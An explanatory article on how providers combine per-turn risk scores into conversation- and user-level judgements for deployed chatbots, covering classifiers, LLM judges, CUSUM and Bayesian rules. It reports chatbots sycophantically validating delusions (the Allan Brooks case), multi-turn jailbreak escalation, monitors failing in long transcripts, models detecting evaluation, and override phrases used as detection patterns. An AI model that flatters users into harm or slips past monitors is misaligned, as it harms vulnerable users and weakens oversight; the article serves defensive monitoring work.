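# Combining risk measurements across multi-turn conversations with deployed AI systems

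## What is being measured, and at which level

Companies that offer chatbots and other AI systems to the public monitor them for harmful requests and replies. Much of this monitoring covers one turn at a time, where a turn is one user message and the system's reply. An automatic check produces a risk signal for each turn, which is any number or flag that carries information about whether the turn is harmful. But harm can develop over a conversation (an ordered sequence of turns in one chat), or over several conversations on different days, even when each turn looks fine by itself. Providers therefore need ways to combine signals from many turns into a judgement about a conversation, a user or the system as a whole.

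Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give an example in which someone asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. The reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and contains nothing that a content policy forbids. The person keeps asking and gets similar replies. After many rounds, the assistant has repeatedly validated the same account and learned which explanations the person accepts. Each reply would pass a check on its own, but someone who read the whole exchange might well fail it, because the person now finds it harder to consider any other explanation. Li and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not claim that every system behaves this way.

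### Risk and its four levels

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls it a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3* page of definitions, has nearly the same wording. Neither definition fixes how to combine the two parts. The usual choice is to multiply them:

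risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

If a harm of severity 1 occurs in one conversation in 1,000, and a harm of severity 100 occurs in one in 100,000, multiplying severity by frequency gives 0.001 per conversation for both. Few people, though, would want to treat the two harms alike.

Monitors measure both factors only indirectly. According to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, a safety test measures whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. But the harm itself mostly happens outside the chat. Li and colleagues point out that a transcript leaves out how the user understood the replies, what other advice they had and what else was going on in their life. If someone grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or the person may have turned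 to it because they were isolated. So a statement such as "2% of conversations are harmful" nearly always means that 2% of transcripts break a written policy.

Any statement of risk also needs a unit, and four are common. Turn-level risk is the chance that one exchange is harmful, which in the simplest case means that the reply is unsafe. Conversation-level risk is the chance that the chat as a whole is harmful, whether or not any reply would look unsafe by itself. User-level risk covers everything one person does with the system over some period. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes why the user level matters: one conversation may contain faint signs of harmful intent, and a later one may contain requests that look benign without the earlier chat. System-level risk is how often, and how badly, the deployed system causes a given harm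 over a period.

Rates per message, per conversation and per user are easy to confuse. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* relays an analysis of more than 391,000 messages from users who had had poor outcomes, which found sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users whatever the facts, in over 70% of the messages. The article also reports that the chatbot facilitated violence in one third of conversations involving violent thoughts. Neither figure measures the share of all users whom a chatbot harms.

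### Why turn risks do not simply add up

Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, and a conversation runs to 50 turns. Adding up the turns gives 5%. If the turns are independent, so that one unsafe reply makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 = 4.9%

Adding the per-turn risks overestimates the total because it counts a conversation with two unsafe replies twice. The error is small here but grows with the number of turns. For 200 turns at 1% each, addition gives 200%, while the formula gives 87%.

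Now suppose that something about the conversation, perhaps its topic or a trick in the opening message, determines whether all 50 replies are unsafe or none are. One conversation in 1,000 then contains unsafe replies, so the risk per conversation is also 0.1%. The turn-level risk is the same in both cases. A provider that knows only that 0.1% of replies are unsafe can therefore conclude only that between 0.1% and 5% of 50-turn conversations contain an unsafe reply.

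The gap widens at the user level. The table shows the chance of at least one unsafe reply for a user who has 20 such conversations, or 1,000 turns in all.

| Unit | All turns independent | Turns within a conversation stand or fall together | All of a user's turns stand or fall together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One turn | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Conversation of 50 turns | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| User with 20 conversations | 63% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

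The expected number of unsafe replies does add up, regardless of how the turns depend on each other. A million conversations from 50,000 such users would contain about 50,000 unsafe replies in every column. If the turns are independent, those replies reach about 31,600 users, most of whom see one or two. If each user's replies are either all safe or all unsafe, about 50 people receive 1,000 unsafe replies each. The second case is an extreme form of a problem Li and colleagues raise, which is that an average can conceal a harmed subgroup.

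Replies in a real conversation are probably partly correlated. They share a user, a purpose and a growing common text, but chance variation in the model's output weakens the correlation.

### Three ways risk spreads over turns

The independence formula fits reasonably well when the same failure has repeated chances to occur. The same input can produce different behaviour because AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, as the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes. A user who asks the same thing ten times has ten chances of getting a reply that the model should have withheld. Anthropic's test rule suits this case, because a model fails a simulated conversation if it gives an inappropriate response at any point (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*).

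In gradual build-up, the chance of failure changes as the conversation goes on. Anthropic warns, in a passage that Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes, that people extract harmful information by escalating step by step, and that a model may handle the first message well and the fifth badly. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, describe a version of this that they call behavioural conditioning. The user keeps reframing a restricted request, as a hypothetical or as research, and rewards each bit of partial compliance, until refusals give way to more and more practical help. The general formula is

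P(at least one unsafe reply) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

where hₜ is the chance that turn t goes wrong given that no earlier turn has. Say that chance is 0.1% for the first 40 turns and 2% for the last ten. The conversation then carries a risk of 21.5%. A tester who tried only opening messages would measure 0.1%, assume independence and arrive at 4.9%.

Some build-up happens in the person and never produces an unsafe reply, as in the example of the user who asks about trust. Li and colleagues observe that repeating an answer can make it seem more credible, and a request can become more persuasive once trust has formed. The order of turns also matters, and a later reply can undo an earlier mistake. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a paper on emotional harms from AI, counts an effect that sets back someone's wellbeing as a harm even if that person does not recognise it as one, so user complaints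 will miss some harms. A long conversation is not in itself a warning sign, because repetition also helps people learn and can give them useful support.

The hardest pattern for a turn-by-turn check is the one in which harmless parts become harmful in combination. Mishra and colleagues sketch a user who asks a series of narrow technical questions. Each answer is acceptable, and together the answers make up a procedure that the system should not have given. Another of their sketches concerns privacy: a user collects innocuous facts about a person until the facts suffice to identify or target that person. If every turn, taken alone, has a true risk of zero, the formulas above return zero for the conversation as well, however long it gets. No adjustment for dependence repairs this, because the turn scores never contained the information. (Mishra and colleagues turn this gap between turn and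 conversation into a formal definition, and they extend it to build-up.)

A monitor can recover some of that information by considering the earlier turns when it scores each new one. In Anthropic's example, as Kumari retells it, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal an intention to target vulnerable people. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use such context when writing its own replies, and in long test conversations its safe-response performance improved by 50% on suicide and self-harm and by 16% on harm to others. OpenAI does not report the underlying rates, so readers can tell that context helps but not how many cases still go wrong.

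### Acting on a conversation and counting harm

Providers measure conversation risk either to decide whether to act on a particular conversation, for instance by warning the user or sending the transcript to a human reviewer, or to estimate how often a harm occurs overall. A number that is useful for one purpose can be badly misleading for the other.

A monitor flags a conversation when the score it assigns reaches a threshold. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a monitor at Anthropic in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation right after each of its own replies. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger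 classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 78% is recall only to the extent that the stronger classifier is right.

A reviewer wants to know the monitor's precision, which is the share of flagged conversations that are really harmful. Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of messages, conversations or users in which the harm occurs. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations, or 0.1%, are harmful. A monitor with 78% recall catches 780 of them, and a false-alarm rate of 1% on the other 999,000 adds 9,990 false alarms, so only 7% of the 10,770 alarms are correct. If 5% of the conversations were harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of 80%.

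Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with a single figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that the detector gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a particular threshold. But it also ignores how common harmful cases are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have very poor precision. A detector can also get a high AUROC without detecting harm. In CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 test conversations, Mishra and colleagues found that every conversation with gradual escalation had three user messages and every one in the comparison group had one, so a program that only counts messages gets a perfect AUROC of 1.0.

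Treating the alarm rate as the rate of harm would overstate the problem almost elevenfold, because the monitor flagged 10,770 conversations in a million, or 1.08%, and the true prevalence was 0.1%. Estimating prevalence requires a representative sample and error rates that the provider knows well enough to correct for, but it does not require being right about each case. Careful reviewers who read a random sample of 10,000 conversations would expect to find about ten harmful ones, give or take six or so, which gives a rough but unbiased estimate of prevalence. The same review is nearly useless as a safeguard, since it misses 99% of the harmful conversations. The two purposes also differ in timing, since an alarm on the last turn may come too late to prevent anything but is soon enough for a monthly count.

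### Why tests before release are not enough

Providers also test models before release, and better tests now cover whole conversations. Kumari describes how Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to the model under test. Such tests can show that a failure is possible, but how often it happens depends on what real users do. Rao and colleagues give several reasons for measuring systems after deployment too: controlled tests leave out the variety of real use, outputs vary even for the same input, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated. This detection can, unexpectedly, make models look worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models often reasoned about the test itself and respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production,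 so the test was useful for ranking models even though its absolute rates were inaccurate. Production data have limits too, because monitors miss cases, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and a change in users or tasks can look like a change in the model.

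## Scoring a single turn

The risk signal for a turn can come from a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier, a language model that rates the turn against written instructions, or how the user responds. These methods differ widely in how much they cost to run. They also make different mistakes, and those mistakes carry over into any score for the whole conversation.

### Word patterns and trained classifiers

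Pattern matching searches the text for listed words, or for patterns such as the format of a card number, and returns a match or no match. It uses almost no compute, less than any other method, and always gives the same result for the same text. But it doesn't account for meaning. Suppose a provider wants to know how often its chatbot calls users by pet names. A search for "honey" and "baby" will flag cake recipes and advice on infant sleep, and it will miss any endearment not on the list. Users who guess what is on the list can also reword their messages to avoid a match.

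A safety classifier is a model trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to sort user prompts and chatbot responses into risk categories. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a classifier that labels a request and its reply each as safe or unsafe, lists the harm categories that apply, and indicates whether the reply was a refusal. Operators can supply their own policy or list of categories.

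Separate verdicts on the user's request and the chatbot's response are useful when someone later combines the turns. With a single flag per turn, ten unsafe requests that the chatbot refused would look the same as ten that it answered. The provider can learn something about the user in both cases, but the chatbot has produced harmful content only in the second.

Classifiers can be very small. The one in *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* (2023) has 66 million parameters and takes eight joined messages as input. Computation per word grows roughly with the number of parameters, so this classifier needs about a hundredth as much as Llama Guard. The main weakness of trained classifiers is that they can miss harms that don't resemble their training examples. For example, a reply that flatters a deluded user may fit none of the categories the developers had in mind.

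### Judges with a rating scale

A judge is a language model instructed to rate a turn or a conversation against a written policy. It returns a verdict or a number, often with a reason, and the provider can change the policy by rewriting the instructions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to annotate the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. For each of 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot presenting itself as sentient, the judge scored from 0 to 10 how well a message matched the description. The cut-off for a match was 7 for most behaviours and 9 for those that concerned harm. The higher cut-off reduces false flags but misses more true cases.

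That score measures how well a message fits a description, not how bad the message is. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also uses a ten-point scale, but there a 10 means clearly harmful behaviour. Averaging an 8 from one scale with an 8 from the other would make no sense. Even on a single severity scale, an 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4.

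Moore and colleagues checked their judge against 560 annotations of their own. The agreement was 0.566 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.613 on a related measure. When a behaviour is rare, values like these leave room for many errors. Suppose the judge and a human each flag 50 of 1,000 messages. They would agree on 90.5% of messages by chance, so a kappa of 0.566 means they agree on 95.9%, but only about 29 of the judge's 50 flags would match the human's.

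Some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 doctors rate single exchanges for safety. The correlation between two doctors who rated the same exchange was 0.41, and the correlation between a doctor and the judge was 0.49 (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking, and 0 none). Averaging several ratings reduces random error. The reliability of one doctor's rating was 0.31, and the standard formula for the average of k ratings is

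reliability of the average = k × 0.31 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.31)

For five doctors this gives 0.69. Running the same judge five times helps less, because averaging does not remove a mistake the model makes every time. In one check, judges rated replies 0.9 points less concerning on average when the same model had written them. Such consistent errors also distort estimates of how common a harm is.

Judges cost more to run than the other automatic methods. The rubric and general instructions for Weilnhammer and colleagues' conversation judge totaled more than 6,200 words, far more than a typical turn. Some of that length was unnecessary, since cutting the general instructions from 1,260 words to 402 hardly changed the scores.

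Running a broad check first also saves money. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues applied five broad classifiers for themes such as loneliness. Each classifier was a language model with a short instruction that returned yes, no or unsure. Another twenty, narrower classifiers ran only where a related broad one had returned yes. The researchers made about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations, or roughly 12 per conversation out of a possible 25. Filtering in two stages loses some recall, however. If the first stage catches 90% of the relevant conversations and the second catches 80% of those it receives, the two together catch 72%.

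### What users' reactions reveal

A user's next message can reveal a problem that was hard to spot in the reply. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro without making clear what it should delete. ChatGPT's code deleted entire rows, and the user wrote back that all their data was gone. A judge given only the first exchange would probably have missed the mistake.

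Sheahan of OpenAI used such reactions to find failures. Judges reviewed past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it and looked for places where the user's mood worsened. They then assessed whether something ChatGPT had done might explain the change. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

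Worsening sentiment is useful for choosing which conversations to examine, but it would be a poor detector of violations. Suppose sentiment worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Then 98% of the flagged conversations contain no violation, and reviewing every flagged conversation would find only 18% of all violations.

People also get upset for reasons that have little to do with harm. One of Sheahan's users was frustrated because ChatGPT's suggestions for getting past a content filter did not work. A judge can recognize such cases by reading the conversation, but it never receives the conversations in which a harmful reply pleased the user, as a reply that confirms a delusion may well do. Complaints and thumbs-down ratings are easy to collect, but they miss the same conversations.

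The judges also rated the severity of each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7. In a separate test, Sheahan compared these ratings with labels from human experts. More capable judges gave ratings closer to the experts', with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1, an older OpenAI model. The stronger judges also found more of the real problems while avoiding false alarms. Letting a judge reason for longer also brought its ratings closer to the experts', but by less. The test set contained a higher share of problematic cases than real traffic does, so the same judges would probably have lower precision in production.

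### The turn alone or with its context

Whichever method a provider uses, it has to decide how much of the conversation to include when it scores a turn. The scorer can receive the turn alone, the conversation up to that point, or the full transcript, including later turns. A common compromise is to include a few earlier messages. Moore and colleagues included the preceding three.

The table compares the options for a conversation of 50 turns with 400 tokens each. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process.)

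| What the scorer receives | Conversation tokens processed | When a score is ready | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each turn alone | 20,000 | After each turn | Misses meaning that depends on earlier turns |
| Each turn with the three before it | 77,600 | After each turn | Misses links to anything older |
| Each turn with the whole conversation so far | 510,000 | After each turn | Can count the same early evidence many times |
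| The full transcript, once | 20,000 | At the end | Comes too late to change the conversation |

If the scorer receives the whole conversation so far at every turn, the total number of tokens grows with the square of the conversation's length, so 100 turns would take about 2 million tokens. Long instructions narrow the gap between this method and scoring each turn alone. An 8,000-token rubric sent with every turn adds 400,000 tokens to each of the first three rows, so scoring with full earlier context takes about twice as many tokens as scoring turns alone, instead of 25 times as many. Providers can reduce the cost of both methods by storing and reusing the computation for text that does not change.

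Some harms are hard to recognise without the earlier turns. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help instead of doing the next step. One such offer is harmless, but the repetition annoyed the user. Context matters even more for detecting one-sided emotional bonds. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes a judge that looks for them by checking every user message and every reply together with the full preceding dialogue, repeating each check several times.

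The choice of context also determines what the combined scores mean. Suppose turn 5 of 50 contains a dangerous instruction and everything else is harmless. A judge that scores each turn alone gives one high score. A judge that receives the conversation so far may give high scores to all 46 turns from the fifth onwards, because the instruction is still in the text. Adding up those scores would count one event 46 times. Phang and colleagues tried to prevent this by marking the last message and telling the model to use the earlier ones only as background. That should help, but the earlier text can still influence the score.

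Scoring each turn in isolation avoids double counting but misses harm that arises only from a combination of turns. A judge with the full transcript can detect such harm, but its scores also reflect later turns that a live alarm would not have. Developers should therefore not use those scores to test a live alarm.

Irrelevant text can also change a turn's score. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) found that irrelevant context around a task can change a model's individual answers in ways that its overall accuracy doesn't show. A monitor could therefore flag different turns with and without that context, even if its average accuracy is the same.

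### How well turn scores track whole conversations

Weilnhammer and colleagues compared scoring turns alone with scoring full transcripts on the same conversations. A language model played users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. It played each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, which produced 810 conversations with 6,329 turns. The simulated user tried to cause a safety failure, and each conversation ended when the model playing the user judged that one had occurred, or after ten turns.

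One judge rated each exchange without the earlier ones as context, and a second, more capable judge applied the same rubric to each whole conversation. A conversation's average turn score correlated with its whole-conversation score at 0.87, so the two methods ranked these conversations similarly.

The correlation still leaves about a quarter of the variation in the rankings unexplained (1 − 0.87² = 0.24), and it would probably be lower in ordinary use. The chatbots differed greatly in safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 for concerning behaviour, close to the minimum of 1, while the next best, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. Almost any reasonable score would separate such models, which raises the overall correlation even if turn scores are much worse at identifying which conversations with a single chatbot went wrong. The conversations were also short, with a median of eight turns, so little could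 depend on something said much earlier.

The main limit, which Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge, is that isolated turn scores cannot show how earlier context changes the meaning of an exchange. They scored turns in isolation so that a rising score would reflect a change in the chatbot's replies and not just a longer transcript. Scoring each turn again with its context would remove the limit but require many more long judge calls, and they leave it to future work. The doctors who checked the turn scores also saw each exchange without its context, so their ratings cannot show how much the missing context matters.

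Turn scores helped find the point where a conversation went wrong. The researchers replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 with a calmer version and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored 0.41 points lower on average than in the unchanged conversations. A single score for the whole conversation would not have shown which reply to replace.

Averaging the turn scores also loses their order. Scores of 2, 5 and 8 have the same average as 8, 5 and 2, although risk rises in the first conversation and falls in the second. Both patterns occurred in the audit.

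### A conversation with flags on almost every reply

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation lasted about 300 hours and contained more than a million words. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages (*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, 2025).

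The tools were classifiers that OpenAI had released as part of its research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that they marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. At these rates, the method of combining turn scores hardly matters, because an average, a count and a maximum would all be high.

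Nobody acted on the signals. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that their output was disconnected from the rest of its safety process. OpenAI replied that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the system responds to people in distress. When Brooks reported psychological harm to OpenAI, its support staff first answered with advice on personalisation settings.

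But these percentages are not enough to show that the classifiers could have picked out Brooks among millions of users. Adler studied the conversation because it had gone badly, and we would also need to know how often the same classifiers flag replies in ordinary chats. A rate of 85% is a strong warning if the typical rate is 10%, but if the typical rate is 70%, many harmless conversations would look similar.

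Normal rates can also vary with the type of chat. When Phang and colleagues ran an earlier set of these classifiers on about 400,000 conversations, most flagged voice chats 3 to 10 times as often as text chats. A threshold that suits text could therefore produce far too many alarms for voice. Phang and colleagues present their classifiers as a way to describe patterns of use and do not claim high precision for individual interactions.

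### Lower accuracy in long transcripts

A provider could give a judge a whole conversation like Brooks's, but judges become less accurate as transcripts get longer. Martin and Roger tested this on transcripts of AI coding agents in *Classifier Context Rot*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when they appeared alone. A judge that misses 2% of such actions in short transcripts would miss 4% to 60% in the long ones.

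Most chats are far shorter than that, so the loss should usually be smaller, but Brooks's million words would exceed 800,000 tokens. In experiments that varied the position of the dangerous action, it was hardest to detect in the middle of a transcript, according to the post presenting *Classifier Context Rot*. Running the monitor at several points improved detection, because some checks then came soon after the action. Repeated reminders to look for dangerous actions helped with obvious cases but not with subtler ones. All of these tests used harmful acts confined to a short stretch of text, and Martin and Roger expect that harm spread over a whole transcript could be even harder to detect.

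## Formulas that turn a sequence of scores into one conversation score

Once every turn has a score, a provider needs an aggregation rule, a formula or model that combines several risk signals into one score. The simplest rules are formulas with a few constants that a developer sets in advance. Trained models can detect more complicated patterns, but they need labelled conversations to learn from.

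Fixed formulas are also fast. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, designed one for proxies, which are programs that sit between an application and a language model and inspect every request. A formula takes microseconds, while asking a second language model to check each request would add 100 to 500 milliseconds, and attackers could try to manipulate that model too.

Two invented four-turn conversations, with each turn scored from 0 to 1, show how the rules differ. In the persistent conversation, every turn scores 0.5. In the isolated conversation, the first three turns score 0 and the last scores 0.3. Every rule discussed here gives the persistent conversation a higher score, but the size of the gap varies between rules, and it varies more when conversations are long.

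### The maximum and the mean

The maximum takes the highest turn score:

score = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

The simplest formula takes the maximum turn score as the conversation score. With a threshold, the monitor then flags a conversation if it would flag any single turn. This suits harms that one reply can complete, such as handing over dangerous instructions, because harmless turns cannot lower the maximum. But the maximum ignores repetition, and each harmless turn adds another chance of a false alarm. If 1% of harmless turns exceed the threshold, independently of each other, the monitor flags 39% of harmless conversations with 50 turns.

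How well the any-turn rule works depends heavily on how each turn is scored. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests the rule on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to give help that it should refuse. When the detector scored each user message alone, the rule flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of harmful ones. When the detector scored each message together with the user's earlier ones, the rule flagged 22.0% of harmless conversations and missed 4.2% of harmful ones. A 22% false alarm rate would still be far too high for a public chatbot.

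Mishra and colleagues scored how far a conversation had drifted from its opening topic and used the maximum as the conversation score. On conversations of equal length, this score had an AUROC of 0.553, barely better than guessing. It ranked two of the three kinds of attack almost perfectly and the third exactly backwards. A version that used a sliding window of turns did no better, with an AUROC of 0.538, and ranked the same kind of attack backwards.

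The mean describes the typical turn:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The mean score suits harms that arise from a chatbot's general conduct, such as constant flattery. In the mental-health audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, it closely tracked whole-conversation scores. The mean is poor at detecting rare events, since one turn at 0.9 among 49 turns at 0 gives a mean of 0.018.

### Why a weighted mean cannot exceed the highest turn

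A developer might want recent turns to count for more, since they are a better guide to where the conversation is going. A recency-weighted mean does this:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Corll examines a version in which the weights rise evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last. For a four-turn conversation, the weights are 1, 1.33, 1.67 and 2.

No choice of weights can lift the result above the highest turn score. Call that highest score M, and let the weights be zero or positive, with at least one above zero. Since every sᵢ is at most M, every product wᵢsᵢ is at most wᵢM. Adding these up gives

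w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ ≤ M × (w₁ + … + wₙ)

and dividing both sides by the sum of the weights shows that the score is at most M. It equals M only if every turn with a positive weight scores M.

Corll encountered this limit with nine hand-written attacks. Five scored only 0.3 to 0.5 on the recency-weighted mean, below the threshold of 0.7, although every user message contained suspicious phrases. A lower threshold would catch those five, but twenty turns at 0.5 would still get the same score as one turn at 0.5.

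### The chance of at least one harmful turn

The independence formula for unsafe replies can also serve as an aggregation rule:

score = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

This formula does give a higher score when risk persists across turns. The persistent conversation scores 0.94, well above the score of any single turn. The result is a true probability only if each turn score is also a probability and the turns are independent, which is rarely the case.

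Small errors in the turn scores also build up. If a classifier gives every harmless turn a score of 0.02, a harmless 50-turn conversation scores 0.64, higher than a short conversation whose only suspicious turn scores 0.6.

Taking logarithms makes the cause clear:

−ln(1 − score) = −ln(1 − s₁) − ln(1 − s₂) − … − ln(1 − sₙ)

Each term on the right is zero or positive, so no turn can lower the total. The rule never subtracts what an ordinary harmless turn would contribute, so long conversations look risky just because they are long.

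### Cumulative sums with an allowance

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, makes that subtraction. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control, where a machine may drift slightly out of adjustment without producing any single measurement that looks alarming. Applied to turn scores, the rule is

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k), starting from G₀ = 0

where k is the allowance, the amount of risk that the monitor tolerates on each turn. The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a chosen limit.

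With an allowance of 0.3, each turn of the persistent conversation adds 0.2 to G, which rises to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and then 0.8. If the limit is 0.6, the alarm goes off on the third turn. In the isolated conversation, G stays at 0 because the last turn's score equals the allowance.

With the floor at zero, a suspicious run brings G to the same value whether it starts on turn 1 or after 16 harmless turns. Without the floor, those harmless turns would bring G down to −4.8, and it would take 24 turns at 0.5 to get back to zero. The drawback is that clean turns can return G to zero, so suspicious turns that are far apart never add up. Three clean turns after the persistent conversation bring G from 0.8 back to 0, so a monitor that checks only the final value would miss the earlier run.

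*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, says the allowance is usually the normal average plus half the shift that the user wants to detect quickly. If harmless turns average 0.1 and turns in harmful conversations average 0.5, the shift is 0.4 and the allowance is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. In a typical setting from the chapter, with a shift of one standard deviation and a limit of five standard deviations, a chart that looks for changes in both directions gives a false alarm about once in 465 measurements.

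*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak detector based on CUSUM. Before each reply, the detector computes a risk score r between 0 and 1 from the internal activity of the chatbot's language model. It converts r to log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), subtracts the average log-odds of harmless conversations, and adds the result to the running sum. When the sum gets close to the limit, the detector also simulates three more turns, once with typical attack messages and once with harmless ones, and raises an early alarm if the two simulations differ enough.

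Yan and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Without CUSUM, the false-alarm rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%, but recall also rose, from 88.7% to 93.8%, and alarms came an average of 1.49 turns before the first harmful reply instead of 1.11. CUSUM therefore reduced false alarms but missed more attacks and slightly delayed alarms, as a stricter threshold without CUSUM would have done. Since the two versions were not compared at equal false-alarm rates, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from accumulating evidence. The conversations also averaged only about five turns, so CUSUM's running sum had little time to build up.

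The allowance that Yan and colleagues chose could cause false alarms in long conversations. They subtract the harmless average itself, so the increments in a harmless conversation average zero and the sum has no tendency to fall after a chance rise. Because the floor cuts off downward swings, the sum tends to grow roughly with the square root of the number of turns, and a long enough harmless conversation would eventually cause an alarm. The usual allowance, halfway between the harmless and harmful averages, makes such alarms much rarer.

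### Bayesian updating of odds

Bayesian updating starts with how common harmful conversations are and revises the odds after each signal:

final odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The likelihood ratio LR is how often the signal occurs in harmful conversations divided by how often it occurs in harmless ones. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, so the starting odds are 1 to 999, and a suspicious turn is three times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones (LR = 3). Four independent suspicious turns multiply the odds by 3⁴ = 81. The odds become 81 to 999, a probability of 81 / 1,080 = 7.5%.

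But if the four signals are copies of one signal, only the first should count. The odds are then 3 to 999 and the probability is 0.3%, 25 times lower. This can easily happen when a judge scores each turn together with all the earlier ones. Real signals usually lie between these extremes, and the correct ratio for a later signal depends on the signals before it. If a second suspicious turn follows the first in 90% of harmful conversations and 85% of harmless ones, the second turn multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

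Clean turns also affect the probability that a conversation is harmful. If 30% of turns in harmful conversations are suspicious, compared with 10% in harmless ones, a suspicious turn has a ratio of 3 and a clean turn has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78. Counting the three clean turns in the isolated conversation lowers its probability from 0.3% to 0.14%.

Multiplying prior odds by each turn's likelihood ratio gives a probability that a provider can check against labelled data, which the other rules don't. Estimating the ratios also requires labelled data. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and resetting that sum to zero whenever it goes negative gives the classic form of CUSUM. CUSUM provably detects a change with the least delay for a given rate of false alarms, but the proof assumes independent measurements with known distributions before and after the change, and chat turns don't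 fit those assumptions well.

### Peak plus accumulation

In the version of March 2026, Corll combines the maximum with a bonus for persistence. A program searches each user message for phrases in several categories. Telling the model that it is now in an unrestricted mode counts 0.5, for example, and claiming that an administrator has approved the request counts 0.3. The turn score is the sum of the matched categories, up to 1. The conversation score is

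score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with any match + 0.15 × (number of different categories − 1) + bonuses

with a cap at 1 and a block at 0.7 or above. (The category term is zero if nothing matches.) There are two bonuses. The program adds 0.2 if scores rise over at least three turns in a row, and 0.7 if the user sends nearly the same message again and again.

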